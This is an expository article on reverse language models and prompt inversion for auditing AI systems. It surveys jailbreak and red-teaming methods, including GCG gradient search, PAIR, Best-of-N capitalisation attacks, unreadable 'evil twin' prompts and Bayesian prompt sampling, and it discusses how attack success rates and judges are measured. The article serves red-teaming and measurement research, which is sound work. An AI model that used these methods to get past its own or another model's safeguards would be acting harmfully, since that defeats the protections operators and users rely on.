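# Reverse language models and prompt inversion for red-teaming and auditing

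## Finding an input from an output

A reverse language model predicts each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens that follow it. It learns to do this by training on text with the tokens in reverse order. Nearly every language model in public use is a forward model, which predicts each token from the ones before it. People who test AI systems for faults are interested in reverse models because a reverse model can take a reply and draft text that might have led to it.

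Such drafts are useful to anyone who knows of a bad output, or fears one, but does not know which inputs cause it. For example, a company may have a customer's screenshot of an insulting answer from its chatbot but not the rest of the conversation. A hospital may want to find out, before launch, whether anything a patient might plausibly type would make its assistant state a wrong dose. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist messages to more than 50,000 followers; the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) recounts that case and defines the auditor's task as searching for inputs x that make a target model (the model under test) produce a harmful output y. The paper calls for inputs that are well-formed language, because nonsense strings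 do not represent what users will encounter, and diverse, so that the search exposes more than one kind of failure.

Prompt inversion means finding a prompt that leads a model to a given output. The goal may be to recover the original prompt, as with the customer's screenshot, or to find any prompt that works, as with the hospital. Researchers call a model trained to produce a prompt from a response an inverse model, regardless of the order in which it generates tokens. A reverse language model is one kind of inverse model.

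The prompt is all the text a model has before it when it starts to answer, and the response is what it then writes. In a chat product, the user's message is only part of the prompt, because the operator usually places instructions ahead of it. A hidden instruction is text in the model's context that the person reading the reply cannot see. For example, a café might tell its assistant to recommend the soup at every opportunity, and customers would see only the recommendations. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its training taught it to refuse. An assistant trained to keep the café's scone recipe secret might reveal it when someone types the request in erratic capitals. A backdoor trigger is an input that activates behavior someone has planted by tampering with the model. A tampered assistant might answer normally until a message contains the words "purple umbrella", and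 then switch to Latin.

### One probability, two directions

A language model assigns a probability to a piece of text by multiplying predictions for its tokens. For a text of n tokens, z₁ to zₙ, a forward model uses this product:

p(z₁…zₙ) = p(z₁) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₁z₂) · … · p(zₙ | z₁…zₙ₋₁)

A reverse language model uses this one:

p(z₁…zₙ) = p(zₙ) · p(zₙ₋₁ | zₙ) · p(zₙ₋₂ | zₙ₋₁zₙ) · … · p(z₁ | z₂…zₙ)

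For "tea is hot", the forward product asks how often a text starts with "tea", then how often "is" follows, then how often "hot" follows "tea is". The backward product starts from "hot" and asks what stood before it. Both are exact, and with perfect predictions they would give the same number. (Trained networks are not perfect, and they do slightly worse backwards, for reasons that belong to a later section.)

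Forward and reverse models make different probabilities easy to compute. Suppose the text is a prompt x followed by a response y. A forward model reads x and gives p(y|x), the probability of the response given the prompt. A reverse model reads y backwards from its last token and continues into x. The product of its predictions for the tokens of x is p(x|y), the probability of the prompt given the response. A reverse model can't be made by rearranging a forward one. As Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) stress in *BayesPrompt*, it is a separate model trained on reversed sequences.

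A forward model does determine the backward probabilities in principle, through Bayes' rule:

p(x|y) = p(y|x) · p(x) / p(y), or, for a fixed output, p(x|y) ∝ p(y|x) · p(x)

Here p(x) is the prior, or how likely the prompt is before the output is known. The likelihood p(y|x) is how often that prompt yields the output, and p(x|y) is the posterior over prompts. The term p(y) is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible prompt, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ prompts of twenty tokens. Ranking a handful of candidates doesn't require this sum, but the candidates have to be supplied first.

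A small example with invented numbers shows what the prior contributes. Let the target output be the sentence "No, the capital is Canberra."

| Prompt | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior share among the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Sydney the capital city of Australia? | 10⁻⁸ | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 95.5% |
| Repeat after me: No, the capital is Canberra. | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.95 | 9.5 × 10⁻¹² | 4.5% |
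| Ten unrelated tokens that happen to work | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.90 | 9 × 10⁻⁴¹ | effectively 0 |

The natural question has a low likelihood because there are many other ways to answer it, and the model produces this exact wording only one time in fifty. A search that maximises likelihood alone therefore selects "repeat after me" (0.95), which shows the auditor only that the model can copy. The gibberish scores almost as high (0.90). Ranking by posterior probability favours the natural question by a factor of about twenty and rules out the gibberish.

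Whether an auditor should want the posterior depends on the threat. It is the right quantity for the hospital, which worries about what patients will type. A determined attacker can use unlikely prompts, so a strange prompt with a high likelihood of producing the output is still a finding when the threat is an attacker.

### Ordinary text and the target model

So far p(x|y) has stood for two different things. A reverse language model trained on web pages estimates what tends to come before y in ordinary text. An auditor wants to know which prompts lead a particular target model to produce y. Both follow Bayes' rule, but the likelihood p(y|x) comes from web text in the first case and from the target model in the second.

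For a model trained only to imitate that same web text, the two should be close. Safety training makes them differ. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) describes it as fine-tuning that raises the odds of safe completions over unsafe ones. It lowers the probability of a harmful output by very different factors for different prompts, which can change how the prompts rank. A uniform factor would cancel in Bayes' rule and leave the ranking unchanged. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of 159 harmful requests, each sent once in plain wording. The paper also tested versions with scrambled letters and random capitals. Across the paper's experiments, when such a version had worked once, sending it again worked about one time in five.

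Suppose the output in the table above were something the target model had learned to refuse, and training had cut the likelihood for the natural question from 0.02 to 0.00001 while leaving "repeat after me" at 0.95. The products become 10⁻¹³ and 9.5 × 10⁻¹², so the second prompt now holds 99% of the posterior. A reverse model trained on ordinary text does not reflect this change, so it still proposes the natural question, which the target model now refuses. Its proposals should work better for harmless outputs, which the target model has not learned to refuse. In either case the proposals are guesses, and the auditor has to test them by running the target model.

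### Forward search

The established alternative skips the backward model. Forward search proposes inputs, runs the target model on them, and keeps those that come closer to the target output. Its best-known form is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, published in July 2023. It starts from a filler string, often twenty tokens that follow the user's request, and repeats four steps:

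1. Compute the loss, −log p(y|x), for a chosen target string y. For jailbreaks the string is usually just an agreeable opening line that restates the request, on the theory that a model which has begun to comply will go on complying.
2. Compute the gradient. The model receives each token as a vector with a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. The derivative of the loss with respect to this vector gives one number per vocabulary entry, a rough estimate of how the loss would change if that entry took the current token's place.
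3. Draw candidate swaps. For each position GCG lists the most promising replacements (256 is a common choice) and then picks a batch of single-token swaps at random from all the lists, typically 512.
4. Run the target model on every prompt in the batch, compute the true loss for each, and keep the prompt with the lowest.

The last step matters because the gradient estimates are crude. They rely on derivatives, which describe infinitesimal changes, but a token is either present or absent. The method also needs the target model's weights (white-box access), so it can't be used directly on a closed commercial model.

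GCG's loss does not include the prior, so GCG is the kind of likelihood maximiser that nearly tied on gibberish in the table. Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested this on 371 trivia questions with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. GCG's prompts often made the answer more probable than the real question did, and they were mostly unreadable. The researchers then added −log p(x) to the loss, a correction that follows from Bayes' rule. The results were still largely gibberish when the search started from a random string, but much more fluent when it started from a question drafted by a reverse model. Apparently the corrected loss does not help much if the search starts from gibberish and can change only one token at a time. The researchers' own method also started from a reverse model's draft, but sampled from the posterior with random edits. It came closer to the real questions than corrected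 GCG did, though the margin was small when both started from a draft.

Two other forward searches need far less access to the target model. One is PAIR, introduced by Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. PAIR has a second language model write a prompt, sends it to the target model, scores the response, and returns all three to the second model for another attempt. It only needs to send prompts and read replies, and in the paper's tests it used at most 90 queries per behaviour, while GCG used about 256,000.

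Best-of-N sampling (Hughes et al.) randomly changes a request's spelling and capitalization and sends each new version to the model until it gets a harmful reply or has sent N versions. It needs access only to the model's sampled replies.

GCG, now more than three years old, serves as a baseline in this literature, but it was never uniformly strong. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, ran it directly against Llama-2-13B-Chat and raised the rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. GCG is therefore a weak baseline for a new method in 2026. Automated auditors, which are AI agents covered in a later section, are stronger competition.

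### Measuring success

The most direct measure is the log-probability of the target output, log p(y|x). It sums the log-probabilities of the output's tokens, so inputs that nearly produce the output still score well. Modest differences in this measure can greatly change how often the model produces the exact output. When Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, produce exact harmful strings, GCG reached an average loss of 0.1 and succeeded 88% of the time, while AutoPrompt, an older gradient method, reached 0.5 and succeeded 25% of the time. To use this measure, an auditor needs access to the target model's probabilities and must know the exact wording to look for.

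Most papers report the attack success rate, which is the share of target behaviours for which at least one prompt succeeds within a stated number of tries, according to a stated judge. The judge, which decides whether a response counts as a success, can be a person, a keyword rule or another model. Changing the judge or the number of tries can change the rate greatly.

#### The number of tries

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, work this out for p = 0.01. The chance rises from 1% for one try to about 60% for 90 and about 98% for 400, although the prompt gets no better. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a published comparison that reported 89% success for a rival method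 and 31% for GCG, but the rival had 392 sampled responses per request and GCG had one. They also asked Llama-2-7B-Chat a set of unaltered requests 50 times each at a high sampling temperature (a setting that makes replies more random), and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once by their judge. Repetition alone can produce high success rates, so a study that allows its own method many tries should allow the unaltered request as many.

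Repeated attacks on a model don't behave like independent draws at one fixed success rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks hiding instructions in a model's prompt succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Independent attempts at 4.7% would succeed 38% of the time with ten and 99% with a hundred. The shortfall at a hundred suggests that some cases are far harder than the average one, which makes it risky to extrapolate from a few attempts to many. Hughes and colleagues got 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 100 altered prompts and 78% with 10,000, and they fitted a power law to the growth. Biroli disputes the law, arguing that its exponent drifts as the number of altered prompts (N) increases, because prompts differ in how well the model resists them. He also separates N from the number of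 responses sampled for each altered prompt (M), which many papers combine with N into a single count of "attempts".

#### The judge

The simplest judge searches the output for refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) gives a list of 29, which includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" but also "illegal", "OpenAI" and "Hello!". A judge using this list would count a full and dangerous answer as a refusal if it opened with "Hello!", and a paragraph of nonsense as a success if it contained none of the listed phrases.

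Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models and scored them with several judges. Translating requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when scored by keyword matching, but 2.7% when scored by a language model that graded whether the response was specific and convincing. When they checked one model's responses to this attack by hand, 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. GCG's success rate fell less steeply, from 66% to 27% averaged over the three models.

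Chao and colleagues measured how far such judges err, using 100 prompt-response pairs that three experts had labelled. The keyword rule passed 23% of the failures and missed 16% of the real jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, passed only 7% of the failures but missed 47% of the jailbreaks. They chose Llama Guard anyway, on the reasonable ground that understating an attack is better than inventing one. What these errors do to a result follows from a formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give:

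expected measured rate = (share of true successes the judge catches) × (true rate) + (share of failures it passes) × (1 − true rate)

Given Chao and colleagues' error rates, an attack that truly works 5% of the time would score about 26% under the keyword rule and 9% under Llama Guard. One that works half the time would score about 54% and 30%.

Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly passes 1% of failures will, given 50 independent chances per request, report success on 39.5% of requests even if every attempt failed. A success rate therefore means little on its own. Zou and colleagues report a 56% success rate for GCG against individual behaviours on Llama-2-7B-Chat, while Chao and colleagues report 2%, with different requests and different judges.

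Reporting how much a successful attack costs avoids part of the problem. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of jailbreaking a model reliably. In its July tests, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

#### Fluency, diversity and transfer

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. In the Canberra example, the natural question has eight tokens and a prior of 10⁻⁸, so its perplexity is 10. The gibberish has ten tokens and a prior of 10⁻⁴⁰, so its perplexity is 10,000. A simple filter can catch gibberish like this, and no ordinary user will ever type it.

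Diversity matters because a search can score well by finding one trick and repeating it. Perez and colleagues measured diversity with Self-BLEU, which checks how many word sequences each test prompt shares with the others; a lower score means more diverse prompts. Their simplest method sampled half a million questions from a language model, and 3.7% drew offensive replies from the target chatbot. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the question-writing model for each offensive reply, pushed the rate above 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the word "invisible", and nearly all of those asked some version of what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. An auditor who wants to find many kinds of failure may be better off with the simple sampling method, despite its lower success rate.

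A prompt transfers if it was found on one model and also works on another. GCG can attack closed models only through transfer. Zou and colleagues optimised prompts on open models and reported success rates of 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2, counting a success if any of four prompts worked. Meade and colleagues tested 13 open models and subtracted the success rate without the added tokens from the rate with them, which measures the tokens' contribution more fairly. They reproduced the GPT-3.5 result but found little transfer to GPT-4. On several open models trained for safety on comparisons between better and worse answers, the average gain was zero. Readable prompts may transfer better. In Chao and colleagues' tests, 27% of the PAIR prompts that had worked on Vicuna also worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% of GCG's. Reverse language models draft readable prompts without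 reference to any particular target, so every trial of one on a real system is a test of transfer.

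## Reverse-trained models tested against gradient search

Within months of GCG's publication, Pfau, Infanger and colleagues (2023) tested whether a reverse language model could find better prompts than GCG could. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors Using Reverse Language Models*, they trained a reverse model with 160 million parameters and used it to look for text that would lead Pythia-160m, a forward model of the same size, to continue with a toxic statement. Their test was more modest than the larger plan Infanger describes on his website, which is to start from dangerous outputs, work back to all the prompts that lead to them, then train the forward model to withstand those prompts. Finding all of them would be difficult because a vast number of prompts can lead to the same sentence.

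### From a toxic string back to its prefix

A reverse model can use an existing architecture and be trained on text with its tokens in reverse order. In August 2023, afterless, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, posted *reverse-pythia-160m*, a reverse model of the same size and kind as Pythia-160m. Afterless listed its training data as the Pile, the large collection of mostly English text on which the research group EleutherAI trained the Pythia models. The sample code reverses the tokens of the sentence "but I told him, the cheese was the best", has the model continue, and reverses the result. The output is the same sentence with new text in front of it.

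Pfau and colleagues gave their reverse model a toxic string and sampled prefixes, meaning text likely to come before it. These prefixes are usually fluent but may not make the string much more likely. For example, "Yesterday" comes before many toxic sentences without making any of them probable. So the researchers used the reverse model to guide a beam search, which builds text one token at a time and keeps a fixed number of the best partial versions at each step. They scored prefixes by the probability that the forward model would write the toxic string next.

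For example, suppose the target is the harmless phrase "the soup was cold" and the beam size is two. The reverse model reads the target backwards and predicts words that might come before it, perhaps "and", "that", "because" and "but". The forward model computes the probability of the whole target after each word, and the search keeps the best two, say "that" and "because". The reverse model then predicts what might come before "because the soup was cold", and the forward model scores the longer prefixes. These steps repeat until the beam contains something like "She sent the bowl back because".

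A search like this can take little compute. With a beam of ten and twenty suggestions for each, a ten-token prefix takes 2,000 runs of the forward model, about as many as GCG uses in four steps at its usual batch size of 512. The search also needs no gradients, which Sheshadri, another co-author, stresses in the summary he posted with the code, where he calls the method black-box. That label is a little too strong, because the search still needs the probability that the target model assigns to a chosen string, and a service that returns only replies doesn't provide that.

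The reverse model's prefixes gave the toxic strings a higher probability on Pythia-160m than GCG's did, and they were also more likely to draw toxic responses from Llama 2, a larger model from a different family. The first result is more surprising because GCG tries to maximise the probability of the target string. If both methods search well, one restricted to plausible text should do worse on that measure than one that can use any string. GCG evidently did not search well, and it can get stuck because it changes one token at a time and sometimes no single change helps.

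In a second version of the abstract, on the NeurIPS conference site, Pfau and colleagues instead describe the reverse model as a tool for finding natural-language prompts that produce specified outputs, and report that it outperforms gradient-based techniques. GCG would do worse in almost any comparison that requires natural language, because nothing in its loss favours it, so the comparison of probabilities is better evidence for the reverse model.

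### What small models and fixed strings leave out

Pythia-160m is a base model, trained to continue text but not to refuse requests, which made it close to the easiest possible target for a reverse model. Pfau's model was probably trained on the Pile, as Pythia was, in which case the two models learned the same text in opposite directions, and no refusal training had made the target's outputs less like that text. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) later trained models to find prompts for a particular target model, which is one way to handle a target that refusal training has changed.

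*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG's success rate fell as model size increased across three newer models, ranging from half a billion to 20 billion parameters. GCG may therefore be an even weaker baseline for the reverse model to beat on large models, but its lower success rate may only reflect that large models are harder to attack with any method.

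An auditor who worries that a chatbot will insult customers doesn't care which insult it uses, but a fixed target string covers only one wording. A prompt that makes that wording likelier may not change the overall rate of insults. Checking only for expected words can also overstate success. In the same 2025 tests, GCG looked far more effective when every reply that opened with the expected words counted as a success than when GPT-4o judged what the reply said.

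Another difficulty is that the words before a toxic sentence in ordinary text are often toxic themselves, so a reverse model will tend to propose a toxic prefix. A base model that continues such a prefix with more toxic text is doing what its developers built it to do. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, had avoided both difficulties by searching for the input and the output together. They required, for example, that the input be non-toxic and begin with "Barack Obama" and that the output be toxic. Any pair that met such conditions was a finding, whatever its exact wording.

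### Unreadable prompts that work

The gibberish prompts that GCG produces can steer a model more precisely than a readable paraphrase can. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues showed this with harmless requests in *Prompts have evil twins* (2023). They took 100 prompts from Alpaca, a set of instructions for training chatbots, and had the open chat model Vicuna-7B write 100 responses to each. Then they hid each prompt and searched for another that would make the same responses as probable as possible.

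Their measure of success was the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which compares the responses that two prompts produce. With x* for the original prompt and x for the candidate, it is the average, over responses y that the model writes to x*, of

log p(y|x*) − log p(y|x)

The first term doesn't depend on the candidate, so the candidate with the lowest divergence is the one that makes the sampled responses most probable. The search can therefore run without the original prompt.

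One of the original prompts was "Describe the star formation process." GPT-4, asked to guess the prompt from the 100 responses, offered "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. Starting from that guess, GCG produced a garbled string with a divergence of 4.4, in which "of stars" was about the only intact phrase. The divergences use natural logarithms, so a typical response to the original prompt was about 12 million times less probable under GPT-4's guess than under the original, and about 80 times less probable under the garbled string. These ratios are large because small differences at each token multiply over a whole response. Melamed and colleagues use the term "evil twins" for unreadable strings that work like the original prompt.

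The odd fragments in these strings contribute to their effect. Replacing tokens at random hurt the twins more than it hurt the original prompts, even though the twins already look half random. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), a follow-up by another group, describes them as a mixture of language-like and non-linguistic tokens. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) reads off a provisional next-token prediction at every layer of the network. In chat-trained models, the predictions for a twin and its original start out similar, diverge in the middle layers and converge sharply in the last few. In base models, they differ more from the start but show the same late convergence.

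The twins also transferred well. Melamed and colleagues ran 100 twins from Vicuna on 14 models and had GPT-4 rate whether each response answered the original request. Gemini Pro earned the top rating on 75 of them, GPT-4 on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36. Every model except Haiku earned it on more than half. GCG's jailbreaks transferred poorly, but the tasks were very different. These twins started from a readable guess and often kept its key words. A string that still contains "aerate soil" is enough for any good model to respond on roughly the right topic, and nothing in the requests called for a refusal.

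In a separate test on the Pythia family, prompts found on large models worked well on small ones, while prompts found on small models worked less well on large ones. Pfau and colleagues tested transfer in this harder direction, from a 160-million-parameter model to Llama 2, whose smallest version has 7 billion parameters. Their reverse model's advantage there is therefore some evidence for readable prefixes, although GCG's weak results were easy to beat.

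### Why a prior helps, and when

In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh and colleagues call these strings pseudoprompts, meaning prompts that make the answer at least as probable as the real question does but have almost no fluency. They argue that pseudoprompts arise because searching for the highest likelihood is an ill-posed problem, with far too many strings that satisfy it.

The Llama model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁵¹ ten-token strings. If readable questions have a perplexity of about 10, there are roughly 10¹⁰ of that length. Even if only one gibberish string in 10³⁰ produced a given answer, about 10²¹ would produce it, or a hundred billion for every readable question. A search that doesn't select for readability will almost certainly end on a gibberish string.

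The prior reverses this, as it did in the Canberra table earlier. Ten tokens of gibberish might have a prior 10³⁰ times lower than a readable question's, and a gain in likelihood on a short answer can't make up for that difference. Even taken together, the many gibberish strings have little prior probability, because a trained language model assigns nearly all of its probability to readable text.

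This argument works for short answers, but not for every pseudoprompt. In the star-formation case, each of the 100 long responses favoured the garbled string over GPT-4's guess by 11.9 in natural logarithms, or about 1,190 in total. The prior's factor of 10³⁰ in favour of the paraphrase adds only 69 on that scale, so the gibberish would still have the higher posterior probability. The original prompt would rank above both, since it explains the responses best and is also fluent, but GCG couldn't find it. Gibberish can be the best solution to GCG's optimization problem when the evidence is a one-line answer, but with a hundred long responses it is a sign that the search got stuck, which a prior can't fix by itself.

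When Melamed and colleagues added a penalty for disfluent text to the search, the new prompts matched the original prompt's effect on the model less well than the unpenalised ones did on 70 of 100 requests. When they restricted the search to common English tokens, the prompts matched about as well as before.

### Sampling questions with Metropolis–Hastings

Nando Tezoh and colleagues therefore changed the search as well as the loss. They used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution known only up to a constant factor. The sampler holds one question at a time, proposes a small random edit, and accepts or rejects the edit. The acceptance rule ensures that, in the long run, the sampler visits each question in proportion to that question's posterior probability.

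The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on NQ-Open, a set of trivia questions with short answers. The first copy is the forward model, which supplies both p(y|x) and p(x). The second was trained with the token order reversed, so it takes a reversed answer and writes a question from back to front. The 371 test pairs came from the same collection as the training pairs, so the reverse model had been trained on the same kind of question it would have to guess.

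Each run begins with a question sampled from the reverse model. From there the sampler replaces tokens in 60% of its proposed edits (at most two at a time), inserts one in 20% and deletes one in 20%. For a replacement or an insertion it picks a position at random and takes the new token from one of two sources: the forward model, which sees only the words to the left, or the reverse model, which sees the words to the right and the answer. If x is the current question and x′ the edited one, the sampler accepts the edit with probability

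min( 1, [p(y|x′) · p(x′) · Q(x|x′)] / [p(y|x) · p(x) · Q(x′|x)] )

Q(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x, and Q(x|x′) is the probability of proposing x from x′. The intractable p(y) cancels because it would appear in both the numerator and the denominator.

In an invented example of one step, the answer is "Canberra", the current question is "what is the largest city in australia", and the proposed edit replaces "largest" with "capital". The forward model supplies the new word.

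| | Current ("largest") | Proposed ("capital") |
|---|---|---|
| Prior p(x) | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Likelihood of "Canberra" | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Prior × likelihood | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Probability of this word after "what is the" | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The product of prior and likelihood is 15 times higher for the edited question. The forward model is three times as likely to propose "capital" as "largest", so the acceptance rule divides by three to keep the sampler from drifting towards words the model proposes more often. The ratio is 15 ÷ 3 = 5, and the sampler always accepts an edit when the ratio is above 1. If it had started at "capital" and proposed "largest", the ratio would have been 1/5, and it would have accepted the edit one time in five.

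Those occasional steps downhill are the main difference from GCG, which keeps the best prompt in each batch. They give the sampler some chance of leaving a dead end. They also mean that repeated runs for the same answer can finish on different questions, which suits an auditor who wants several routes to an output. (The researchers kept the last question of each run and discarded the rest.)

### What the starting point contributes

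The comparison included three other searches: plain GCG, GCG with the prior added to its loss, and GD-PEZ. GD-PEZ treats the prompt as a list of continuous vectors and adjusts them by gradient descent, mapping each vector to the nearest real token before computing every gradient. Nando Tezoh and colleagues ran each of these searches once from random tokens and once from the reverse model's draft. They ran their own sampler only from the draft.

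| Search | Start | Probability of the answer, compared with the real question | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | random | much higher | very low |
| GCG | reverse draft | much higher | better, still far below real questions |
| GCG with prior | random | about equal | very low |
| GCG with prior | reverse draft | lower | overlaps substantially with real questions |
| GD-PEZ | random | about equal | very low |
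| GD-PEZ | reverse draft | about equal | better, still far below real questions |
| Sampler | reverse draft | slightly lower | closest to real questions |

Starting from the reverse model's draft made the prompts from every search more fluent, especially those from GCG with the prior. Plain GCG gained less, presumably because its loss doesn't penalize token swaps that make the draft less fluent. The draft didn't make the prompts more effective, at least as measured by the probability of the answer, which didn't improve for any search and fell for GCG with the prior.

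The printed examples suggest that much of the final wording comes from the draft. For the answer "Roger Federer", three of the four searches that started from a draft ended on a question beginning "who won the world's", followed by something about a player and tennis. The three searches used different algorithms, so they are unlikely to have arrived at that odd phrase independently.

The sampler's acceptance rate, which settled at about 2%, also supports the same conclusion. Nando Tezoh and colleagues take this as a sign that the runs began in a region of high probability and needed only local refinement. It could equally mean that the sampler has difficulty moving and stays near wherever it starts. The experiment includes neither a run from random tokens nor a score for the reverse model's drafts before editing, either of which would help distinguish these explanations.

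Once the sampler was running, the reverse model gave no further advantage. Its edits led to the same average score and acceptance rate as the forward model's, even though only the reverse model has access to the answer. In theory, both should reach the same distribution because the acceptance rule corrects for the source of the proposals, and a better source can only get there sooner. Both sets of runs started from reverse-model drafts, so the matching results are not enough to support the researchers' conclusion that the sampler mixes well, meaning that it explores the distribution thoroughly.

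### The judge's count

In *BayesPrompt*, a language model compared four questions, one from each search, for each of the 371 answers and chose the one most likely to elicit the answer naturally. It chose the sampler's question 329 times, GD-PEZ's 23 times, plain GCG's 13 times and the one from GCG with the prior 6 times. On a separate grammar score from 0 to 1, the sampler's questions clustered above 0.9 and the others mostly around 0.4 to 0.5.

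The comparison was uneven because the three losing searches started from random tokens, while the sampler started from the reverse model's draft. GCG with the prior comes close to the sampler when it starts from the same draft, but the judge never evaluated that version. The 329 to 6 result therefore combines the effects of the sampler and the draft, and the table above suggests that the draft accounts for much of it.

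The judging instructions biased the result further. The judge had to consider naturalness and the presence of non-English characters, which counts heavily against gibberish regardless of its effect on the target model, although the most weight went to whether the question's meaning pointed to the answer. The judge also had to report results under the names of the four methods, so the candidates must have been labeled by method. A judge that had read about these methods could have guessed which one was new.

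Most importantly, the judge assessed whether a question looked likely to elicit the answer, and many of the printed examples don't elicit it. For an answer that named the two sides in the First World War, the sampler produced "was the and fought in ww1 together too?", and the model replied "France". For the decade in which tomatoes reached Spain, it produced a garbled question about controversies since 1996, and the model replied "The Republican Party". The paper prints results from all four searches in this comparison for 13 answers. The sampler's question elicited the target answer for two of them, and plain GCG's gibberish also did so for two. Thirteen hand-picked examples can't establish a rate, but the researchers had no reason to choose unfavorable ones.

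GCG's prompts often fail to produce the right answer even though they make it more probable than the real question does, probably because a model with a billion parameters has learned little trivia. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 2% after the real question, a search can triple that and the model will probably still generate a different answer. An auditor should therefore run the recovered prompt and read the reply, even when the probabilities look good.

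The failures also tend to match the original question's type but not its subject. For the answer "1962", the original question was about when a national park was founded, and the sampler returned one about when a song came out. It had no way to identify the subject, since thousands of questions have "1962" as their answer. The posterior for such a short output is spread over all of them, so a good method should return a variety of questions. Recovering the original requires a longer or more distinctive output.

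### Drafting and checking

In both experiments, the reverse model proposed text and a forward model selected what to keep. Pfau and colleagues used the reverse model to propose every token and got prefixes that worked better than GCG's. Nando Tezoh and colleagues used it mainly for the first draft, where its benefit was fluency. The targets may explain the difference. A base model will produce toxic text after almost any suitable lead-in, while a trivia answer depends on one fact that the question has to specify.

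It is less clear whether the draft has to come from a reverse model. Guesses from GPT-4, an ordinary forward model, worked similarly as starting points for Melamed and colleagues. GPT-4 alone did about as well as GCG from a random start, but GCG starting from GPT-4's guess beat GCG from a random start on 90% of the prompts. Neither of the reverse-model experiments compared a reverse model's draft with a forward model's guess when both were followed by the same search. A reverse model still has practical advantages. It can be very small, it produces as many different drafts as an auditor wants, and if trained only on plain text, it won't refuse to guess what came before something offensive.

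Neither experiment shows that a reverse model can produce prompts that get past a refusal, because Pythia-160m doesn't refuse and trivia doesn't provoke refusals. Readable drafts could be a handicap against a model trained to refuse, because a search that starts from a plainly worded request and makes only small edits may never get far enough from it to avoid a refusal. The drafts also can't be better than the reverse model's predictions, which suffer from what Pfau and colleagues call "the inherent difficulty of reverse prediction".

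## Why text is harder to predict backwards

When researchers train matched pairs of forward and reverse language models, the reverse model usually ends up slightly worse, even though reverse prediction should in theory be no harder. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, so its total loss on a text depends only on the probability it gave to the whole text. The forward and backward products given earlier are both forms of the chain rule, and they give the same probability for the whole text when the predictions are perfect.

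### Equal totals

Suppose a café's order slips have two words each and only three orders ever occur. Half the slips read "hot soup", a quarter read "hot tea" and a quarter read "iced tea". Perfect models would give these probabilities:

| Order | Forward: first word, then second | Backward: second word, then first | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot soup | 3/4 × 2/3 | 1/2 × 1 | 1/2 |
| hot tea | 3/4 × 1/3 | 1/2 × 1/2 | 1/4 |
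| iced tea | 1/4 × 1 | 1/2 × 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Average loss (bits) | 0.81 + 0.69 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | |

The two models have the same total loss, but it is distributed differently between the words. The forward model has fairly low loss on the first word, because most slips begin with "hot", and then incurs more loss predicting the second. The reverse model starts with soup and tea equally likely, but after "soup" it can predict "hot" with no further loss.

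Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, use this fact to interpret differences in loss between trained forward and reverse models. A model's average loss is the entropy of the text plus the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's. The entropy is the same in both directions, so if the reverse model has the higher loss, it has learned the distribution less well.

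In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove that the totals match for any fixed order of tokens, even a scrambled one. They also point out that several earlier comparisons left out the marker that begins each text, so the models never had to predict the first token they read. In the café example, this omission would leave 0.69 bits forward and 0.5 backward, so a perfect reverse model would look better than a perfect forward one.

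### The measured gap

Claude Shannon compared forward and backward prediction in 1951 by having people guess letters. Guessing backwards felt much harder to them, but their scores were only slightly worse. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that language models are also slightly worse at predicting text backwards.

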